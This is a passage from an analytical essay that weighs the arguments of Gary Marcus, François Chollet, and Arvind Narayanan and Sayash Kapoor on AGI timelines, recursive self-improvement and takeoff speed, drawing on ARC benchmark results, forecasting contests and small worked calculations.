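The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are independent, which Marcus made for simplicity. But an AI reliable enough to do research would make several of the later steps more likely. If the first step has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is about 1 in 2,600, ten million times higher than Marcus's result. A low probability for one detailed scenario is also weak evidence against sudden arrival in general, which could happen in many other ways.

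Much of the essay is about timelines. Marcus says that a delay in any step delays every later step, and he concludes that AGI is probably "years if not decades" further off than the scenario claims. But starting later doesn't make those steps slower.

His point about training data does affect how fast AGI might arrive. Like LeCun, he notes that mathematics and programming suit training because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody can check an invented answer about how a 30 percent tariff would affect the world economy. An AI that trains on its own output might therefore improve very fast in some fields and slowly in others, becoming superhuman in one kind of work after another. This fits what has happened in mathematics. The argument gives less reason to expect a limit on self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of running code and measuring the result.

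In June 2026 Marcus responded to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and acknowledged that this had not happened. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he argued that Anthropic had only shown a faster coding tool under human control, and that AGI would need new ideas. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If half of a research project is coding and the coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long as before. Even instant coding would only halve the time. But this calculation doesn't apply to an AI that also comes up with the ideas, which is the case Anthropic was worried about.

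Marcus doesn't say in either essay how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. He has discussed the subject in conversation, including about 13 minutes on recursive self-improvement in Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) and takeoff speeds near the end of the debate with Kokotajlo. He rejects a jump by 2027 with known techniques but hasn't ruled out one with techniques not yet invented. Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026) reports that he said again at a conference in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027.

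In his earlier writing, Marcus tended, if anything, to expect large changes. In a 2013 *New Yorker* piece (excerpted in Afflictor's *A Robot That Is Designed To Play Chess*), he predicted that computers would eventually "be able to program themselves" and reason in ways people can hardly imagine. He also wrote there that the only real difference between enthusiasts and skeptics was "a time frame" (quoted in 33rd Square's *Artificial Intellligence*, 2013). At the time, he guessed that human-level AI was at least about forty years away.

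Someone who considers sudden and gradual arrival equally likely isn't predicting either one. Marcus's remarks about slow engineering suggest that he leans toward gradual arrival, but anyone who counts him as a firm believer in it is inferring this from his long timeline.

### Piece by piece or all at once

Marcus could still make a good argument for gradual arrival. People assemble hybrid systems from parts that are useful separately. A planner can move blocks and a proof checker can check proofs long before anyone combines them into AGI. If each kind of work needs its own symbolic program, engineers have to build these programs one at a time. If AGI needed 1,000 of them and engineers finished 50 a year, the work would take twenty years, and people would be able to see the progress throughout.

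But Marcus wants a system that works out the right rules for itself. If someone built such a system, and each copy could write one of those programs in a day, ten copies would finish all 1,000 in 100 days. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, are already working on related problems, and language models now write a great deal of code.

The parts to be joined are also mature. Programmers have spent decades building databases, planners and proof checkers, and companies have spent enormous sums on neural networks. A better way of connecting them could use these existing tools and networks immediately. If the energy savings in the Tufts experiment carried over to other work, existing data centers could also run many more copies of the combined system, though results from a block puzzle are weak evidence that the savings would carry over.

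Claude Code is some evidence that a hybrid can produce results quickly. In May 2025 Marcus thought that agents able to help greatly with AI research would probably remain buggy demos "for years." Eleven months later he called Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model and credited its symbolic parts. He could answer that it still makes many mistakes and only helps programmers. Earlier hybrids such as AlphaProof were also very good in one field without leading to similar success in others. But if he is right about why Claude Code works, the first of his four steps produced results sooner than he expected, and he has given no reason to think that the last one will be slower.

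### Why he wants regulation anyway

Marcus wants much more regulation of AI than LeCun, who trusts engineers to correct faults as they appear and has opposed strong regulation of AI development. Marcus testified at a US Senate hearing on AI oversight in 2023, and at the December 2026 conference he called for global regulation modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that decides whether new medicines can be sold. In October 2026 he argued that self-regulation by companies would not be enough and that AI would cost lives, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

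He doesn't base this on an approaching superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 and said that focusing on such fantasies had made it harder to address the harm AI already does. But he wants governments to prepare for AGI. In his essay on *AI 2027*, he said he couldn't promise that AGI wouldn't come within ten years, and that the world would still be unprepared then if it didn't start now. A drug-style regulator needs time to examine each product, so it would work best if AI improved gradually. If the last steps were quick, the regulator would have to exist before they began.

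## François Chollet: efficient learning of new skills, and limits on self-improvement

François Chollet created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Like Marcus, he wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, but he wants the AI to write those programs itself whenever it faces a new problem. He has at times expected AGI within about five years, which is early for a scaling skeptic. His argument against explosive self-improvement by AI is one of the best known, and it has almost nothing to do with language models.

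### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would cope with a new one. For example, we reasonably take good chess as a sign of intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game, but a chess program's skill may only show how intelligent its programmers were.

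He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, and averaged over many tasks, his definition is:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice rounds and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, although both would get the same score on a normal test. A language model can contain a great deal of knowledge without being very intelligent in this sense, because it needed so much text to acquire that knowledge.

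ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a stricter standard than being able to do people's work. An AI that needed a million examples to learn accounting wouldn't meet it, but could still replace accountants. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word.

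### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in each pair some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. A simple one might go like this:

1. The first grid shows a green ring in the middle of a black background. In its partner, the inside of the ring is yellow. The rule could be "color the middle of the grid" or "color the inside of the ring."
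2. In the second pair the ring is in a corner, and its inside again turns yellow. That eliminates the first guess.
3. The third pair has a ring with a gap in it, and nothing changes. So the rule applies only to closed rings.
4. The test grid is larger and has five rings, two with gaps. The solver should fill in the other three and leave everything else alone.

Memorizing old ARC puzzles helps little, because the next one has a different rule. For years, larger language models made little progress on the test. According to The Decoder, Chollet observed that even models as large as GPT-4.5 barely improved, and he took this as evidence that developers were confusing memorized skill with general intelligence.

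### Program synthesis, the ingredient he thinks is missing

A short program can express the rule in that puzzle. It starts at the edge of the grid, spreads through every connected black cell, and colors the remaining black cells yellow. Program synthesis means getting a machine to find such a program from the examples. The machine can test each candidate on the example pairs and keep one that reproduces them all.

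There are far too many possible programs to try them all. With 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 100^3, or a million, three-step programs and 100^6, or a trillion, six-step programs. Chollet wants a neural network to guess which operations look promising. If it could narrow the choice to five at each step, only 5^6 = 15,625 six-step programs would remain. The network's guesses would be something like intuition, but the program found this way would be an exact rule that the machine could check and reuse.

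Chollet described a similar blend in a July 2017 essay, *The Future of Deep Learning*, and expected the whole system to be learned with little or no human involvement. He later founded a company, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, his co-founder at ARC Prize. Ndea is trying to build AI that uses deep learning to guide program synthesis, and hopes to use it to speed up science.

Program search can be very cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of a public set of puzzles from ARC's harder second version, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.53 percent in the official contest. This gives some support to Chollet's idea of combining program search with neural networks, but by late 2026 other systems were doing far better.

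### The scores

By November 2026 the leading models had nearly solved the first two versions of the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set from 2025. ARC Prize also runs a contest in which systems must work offline. The best entry in 2025 solved 24 percent of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles at about $0.20 per puzzle. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's contest with 91.25 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

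ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by exploring. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports early scores of only 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but scores soon rose.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard settings | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
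| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

Under the standard settings, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long sessions. The runs behind Astra's two September scores cost about $26,000 and $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Paying human players cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

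News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two scores came from different settings. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Even that may exaggerate how abruptly the models improved, since OpenAI had already said that Sol could beat Opus 5 with two additional settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings if they are general-purpose, available to every customer and clearly reported with their cost.

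Astra also learned efficiently. With OpenAI's settings, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize, which designed the test to measure the remaining gap to AGI, had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, so it didn't foresee how quickly this part of the gap would close. It had noticed that models tend either to miss a game's mechanics or to play about as efficiently as people, so a steady rise in ability could still produce a sudden jump in scores.

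ARC Prize doesn't describe Astra as AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and end at a definite goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that gets the right output has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems, which the ordinary score doesn't show. Cost also matters if intelligence means efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

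Astra's methods fit part of Chollet's theory. Astra recorded the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. When testers let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. Chollet can cite this as evidence that AI needs programs, but a language model wrote them, so supplying them may not require a new paradigm.

### How his dates have moved

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. At the time, Chollet thought AGI might be about ten years away. In 2025 he shortened his estimate to about five years. By then he saw the field moving toward systems that adapt to a new problem while working on it, and he believed the large AI companies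 were also pursuing program synthesis.

After Astra's results on his own test in September 2026, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and again moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

If OpenAI did delay the right idea by drawing researchers toward language models, the delay also made a sudden arrival of AGI easier, because more chips will already be in place when someone finds that idea. A search method that needs as little compute as Case and Danger's would let those chips do even more, provided that it worked on problems much harder than grid puzzles.

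### His case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet's reasons for expecting gradual progress come from an essay he published in November 2017, five months after the transformer was introduced. Its original title called an intelligence explosion impossible, though his website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued against the idea that recursive self-improvement would soon leave humanity far behind. Nine days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an almost line-by-line response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

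Chollet first argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it relies on having hands and a human childhood. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He thought improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, joked that by this logic a faster processor is no use without a new keyboard and mouse.

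Yudkowsky answered that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He used coin flips to show how one method can still be more general than another. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from what it sees. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it estimates:

chance of heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

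After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67 percent. The rule works for almost any biased coin, but it can't detect strict alternation between heads and tails, which a person would notice. People are general enough to walk on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for.

He also pointed out that needing some experience isn't the same as needing a lot. Chollet's later definition of intelligence strengthens this reply, because under it a more intelligent system needs less experience. Astra needed less than most people did, at least in small games. A computer can play a thousand games overnight, but the argument from situation is still persuasive where experience is slow to collect, as in a five-year drug trial.

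Chollet's second argument was that most human ability lies in culture and tools. A genius born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to work with. People with extremely high IQs today don't take over the world. He wrote that civilization as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build an intelligence greater than its own.

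But human brains are all very similar, so the small differences in what people achieve are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also mentioned a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together. Both examples are games with clear winners, which makes them easier than research. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he noted that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than ours.

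Barak's point is the strongest objection to the cultural argument. Chollet pictured one AI working alone, but companies can run many copies that share what they learn. Language models have also already absorbed much of written culture. AGI would therefore start with most of the advantages that the ancient genius lacked.

### Whether friction prevents a jump

Chollet's third argument matters most for takeoff. He observed that self-improving systems are everywhere. Better factory robots build better factory robots, and money makes more money. But these systems don't grow explosively, because some other part becomes a bottleneck. He thought science was the best comparison. The resources put into science have grown exponentially, but by his account physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. New researchers have more to learn, and larger groups are harder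 to coordinate. He concluded that AI would also improve at a roughly linear pace. He repeated the point about bottlenecks in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*.

Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially despite the bottlenecks. He broadly accepted that scientific progress had been linear in recent decades but blamed human bureaucracy. Barak thought progress had been accelerating, because each discovery provides tools for the next. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a good unit for scientific progress.

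Suppose Chollet is right about science, though. His claim is that exponentially growing effort produces linear progress. That doesn't tell us what would happen if effort suddenly jumped. Imagine that every 20 years of ordinary progress makes further discoveries twice as hard, while research effort doubles every 20 years to compensate. Progress is then linear. Now AI multiplies effective effort by *k* and holds it there. The time needed for *n* twenty-year blocks of ordinary progress is:

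time in years = 20 × (2^*n* − 1) / (*k* × ln 2)

| Effort multiplied by | 20 years' progress | 40 years' progress | 100 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 months | 21 months | 18 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 1 month | 11 months |

The factor of 50 is Yudkowsky's guess at how much faster AI research would go if the researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers didn't speed up. Even he expected bottlenecks to cancel most of the gain. The table still shows four decades of progress in under two years, followed by a marked slowdown. Friction ends the burst, but AI might already be far beyond human ability by then.

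Chollet would probably deny that effective effort could jump fiftyfold. If experiments or chips limit research, adding more thinkers won't help much. This is a serious argument for gradual arrival under any paradigm, but its strength depends on how much these bottlenecks limit AI research. Saying that every self-improving system meets friction doesn't settle that question. As Yudkowsky noted, an investment account and a nuclear bomb both contain positive feedback loops, but the bomb's runs far faster.

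### A missing ingredient and a gradual takeoff

None of the three arguments is about language models or depends on their failing, so someone who expects scaling to produce AGI could accept all of them. If Chollet became convinced that scaling was enough, he would still have the same reasons to expect a gradual takeoff.

Without the friction argument, Chollet's other beliefs suggest that AGI would arrive suddenly. He thinks AI mainly lacks one ingredient, which he can name, and he has expected researchers to supply it within several years. LeCun has more reason to expect gradual progress, because he lists many parts that must work together. A system that could write its own programs for any new problem could also work on AI research.

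Chollet has moved his AGI date forward without having to give up the argument of his 2017 essay, which he still lists on his website. But he and his colleagues now treat self-improvement as something to measure. ARC Prize wrote in its September 2026 announcement, which Chollet reviewed, that it was exploring how its next tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement. If AI systems can improve their successors, such a test could show whether each round of improvement takes more effort than the last, as Chollet's argument predicts.

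## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: slow effects whatever the technology can do

Chollet's bottlenecks slow AI research itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the most important bottlenecks lie outside AI, in hospitals, courts, factories and people's working habits. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its major economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it. They still expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

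### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and eventually institutions reorganize around the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. Narayanan illustrated the stages with programming and electricity in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in July.

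| Stage | Electricity | AI in programming | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Electromagnetism, alternating current | Language models that can write code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Mistakes can be costly, so testing takes time |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace steam power and change little else | Engineers learn which ways of using agents work | People change their habits slowly |
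| Adaptation | New factory layouts, jobs and labor laws | Perhaps custom software for every team | Firms and governments have to reorganize |

A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, and gears and belts carried its power to every machine. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with electric power and leaving the rest of the factory alone, which didn't work. The advantage of electricity was that it could power a machine anywhere in the factory, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. But they also had to train and hire people differently, and governments had to write new labor laws. Narayanan says working all this out took 40 years.

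Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from the economist Paul David, who compared computers with electricity in a well-known 1990 article. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came slowly, only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 5 percent of a country's output and doubles its productivity, total output rises by only about 5 percent. But very fast growth can be easy to miss while a sector is small, as with the imaginary AI sector that quadrupled every year and soon dominated the total.

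The comparison with electricity has a weakness. An electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, but an AI that is good at planning could help a firm reorganize, and a new company can build itself around AI from the start. So 40 years is a poor guide to how long AI will take, even if laws and habits change no faster than they used to.

### The speed limits before the last stage

Products take a long time to develop when mistakes are dangerous. The April 2025 essay contrasts driverless cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in a few hours. In both cases, a better system can practice in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improves it further. AlphaZero could repeat this loop as fast as its chips allowed, but car companies had to limit how much each new version drove until they knew it was safe, and the process took over two decades. The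 essay also cites a tool from the medical-records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Even a very capable AI agent may be too unreliable to work alone. In his keynote, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at 70 percent of tasks, or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. A company can give the first agent only the work it does well. If it gives the second agent ten tasks in a row, the chance that all ten succeed is:

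0.7^10 ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percent

Ordinary benchmarks can give a reliable agent and an unreliable one the same score. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

People also take time to start using products that are already available. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay which stressed that making a product available isn't the same as people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. The original essay cited a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's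 impact?*, still called AI a "rounding error in everyday life" in September 2026.

The speed limit on invention bears most directly on a missing idea. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that researchers herd around popular approaches, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. This is a good reason to think that the replacement for language models could take a long time to arrive. It gives little reason to expect slow progress afterwards, because the same herding would bring thousands of researchers at once to a new approach that became popular.

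### Gradual change without a failure of scaling

In their 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that scaling alone was very unlikely to produce AGI. They also argued that the smooth curves behind scaling can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not which new abilities it will gain. But they don't use either claim as a premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that their argument would apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up."

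Interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in their guide to the essay. They expect slow effects even if abilities keep rising rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They add that the argument covers every kind of AI, not just language models.

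Narayanan and Kapoor are two of the best-known people who both doubt scaling and expect gradual change, but they don't derive one view from the other. If they became convinced that language models would reach AGI within a year, they would still expect the economy to take decades to absorb it. In his keynote, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could eventually transform the economy without getting any better.

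Narayanan and Kapoor are answering a different question from LeCun or Chollet. They say they reject fast takeoff, but nearly all of their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. Takeoff concerns ability, and AI could go from weaker than a person to far stronger in six months while hospitals went on working much as before. The paper would then be right about hospitals but of little help in predicting the jump in ability.

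Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for AI that is much more capable than the word "normal" suggests. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to. The writer thought such a system would have to reason and learn about as well as a person. Narayanan would probably reply that the technology is normal because the executive is still in charge, but he would be conceding most of what people mean by AGI.

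### Why they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence

In his keynote, Narayanan treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. Many AI researchers instead expect recursive self-improvement to lead quickly to AGI and then superintelligence. If a company says its AI built its own successor, it may mean only that the AI tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which software has done for years. Or it may mean that the AI replaced the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to raise speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, much more than creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

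Narayanan and Kapoor think even strong self-improvement would run into limits outside the AI itself. New medicines need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. As in Marcus's calculation about coding, speeding up one part of the work doesn't shorten the rest, and no improvement in an AI's design would make patients respond sooner. Some problems also have inherent limits. No intelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly.

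These are good reasons to expect slow progress in medicine, but they don't show that superintelligence is impossible. A machine could be far better than the best people in nearly every domain and still have to wait for a drug trial. There is no such wait in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If a sudden jump happened first in those fields and in AI research, slow drug trials would do little to prevent it.

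Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that comparing AI with unaided people is a mistake. They believe that our learning and tools limit what we can do much more than our biology does, so better AI makes people more capable too. They care about power over the world, and they want people equipped with AI to keep ahead of AI acting alone. Narayanan discussed this view in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The argument works only while the person adds something, and in chess, which they accept as an exception, a person helping a top program now adds almost nothing.

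In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even automating every task in most office jobs would cause no sudden change. AI can take over anything people understand well enough to describe as a task, and people will do the necessary but hard-to-define work between the tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He thinks "full" self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could break that control, and he suggests regulating it. Keeping the bottleneck is therefore partly a choice, and a company racing its competitors may choose to remove it.

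The AI as Normal Technology guide admits in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The keynote likewise says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. These are fair concessions, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind, because a breakthrough in recursive self-improvement should.

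AI's contribution to AI research is already substantial. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two, and it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. These figures imply that without that help, research would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR stressed how uncertain the estimate was, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it.

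A doubling is far from an intelligence explosion, and people still direct the research. But Narayanan had argued in his September note that automating tasks needn't speed up progress, and METR's estimate suggests that it did at Anthropic. He could answer that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress, since he thinks we can recognize progress only in retrospect.

### Scott Alexander's reply

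Scott Alexander and his colleagues responded to the essay in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

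The guide gives a much lower figure for doctors, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Most doctors in the survey used AI in some way, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The gap between 12 and 76 percent probably reflects differences in the studies' questions more than differences among doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that occasional use is weak evidence that hospitals have changed, but Alexander is also right that a doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient has skipped the slow institutional decision on which the essay's argument depends.

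His better objection is that rapid takeoff needs very few users. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the important adopters are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and start using new models immediately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* similarly contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each advance will depend on products and feedback from the outside world. If research inside one company is enough, we can learn almost nothing about takeoff from the 40 years that factories needed.

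Alexander also disputes the speed limit that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from driverless cars. Like LeCun, he notes that teenagers learn to drive quickly. LeCun concludes that language models lack something essential, while Alexander concludes that companies needed two decades because their machines learned inefficiently, which future machines may improve on. Together, these arguments are a problem for skeptics who expect AGI to arrive gradually. If the missing idea is a way of learning from little experience, as Chollet also believes, finding it would remove one of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Drug trials would still take years, because even a fast learner would have to wait for patients' results.

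The AI Futures Project calls self-improvement the key point of disagreement and complains that the essay treats it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no such moment, but argue that a smooth curve can still be extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

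Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, writing in the guide that Alexander had mostly talked past them because each side's worldview rests on closely linked assumptions. On self-improvement, they repeated that the bottlenecks are external and added that more research problems stood in its way than they had realized. They didn't really explain how an external bottleneck would restrain an unreleased system that was improving inside a laboratory. A company that uses such a system for its own research has already deployed it where it could speed up AI most, so the question remains even if they reply that a system can do neither good nor harm until someone deploys it.

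### How their predictions have done

Narayanan and Kapoor made few checkable predictions, but they boldly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which comes from chance and which no amount of intelligence can remove.

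A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and square it. Suppose an event really has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster who says 70 percent will have an average error of:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22, and even a perfect machine could improve on that by only 0.01. Alexander and his colleagues accept that such limits exist and think forecasting is a well-chosen example, but they see no reason why the limit should be at the level of today's best human forecasters.

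By late 2026, AI systems had caught up with professional forecasters but had not clearly passed them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. Four of the ten still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points.

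The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. That is a serious flaw, but the professionals in FutureEval competed live and barely outperformed AI.

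Others think AI systems already forecast better than humans. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it at conferences. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) is more persuasive because he changed his mind, although he works with an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major tournament, including first, he thought they were close.

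The prediction has held so far. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, the machines should now level off near the performance of the best human teams. The machines' rapid improvement before that point doesn't show whether they are right, because we would see it whether the limit is just above human performance or far above it.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. This is harder to test, because a high-stakes experiment would harm people whenever the persuasion succeeded. Researchers can use small sums of money instead, but persuading someone to give up a few dollars is not much like persuading them to give up their savings.

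Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are also confident that AI won't replace software engineers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they describe software work as a sandwich in which engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver something they can answer for. AI compresses the middle layer, which Narayanan estimates was only about a third of the work before AI. They report that many companies have AI write nearly all their code and have not had mass layoffs as a result.

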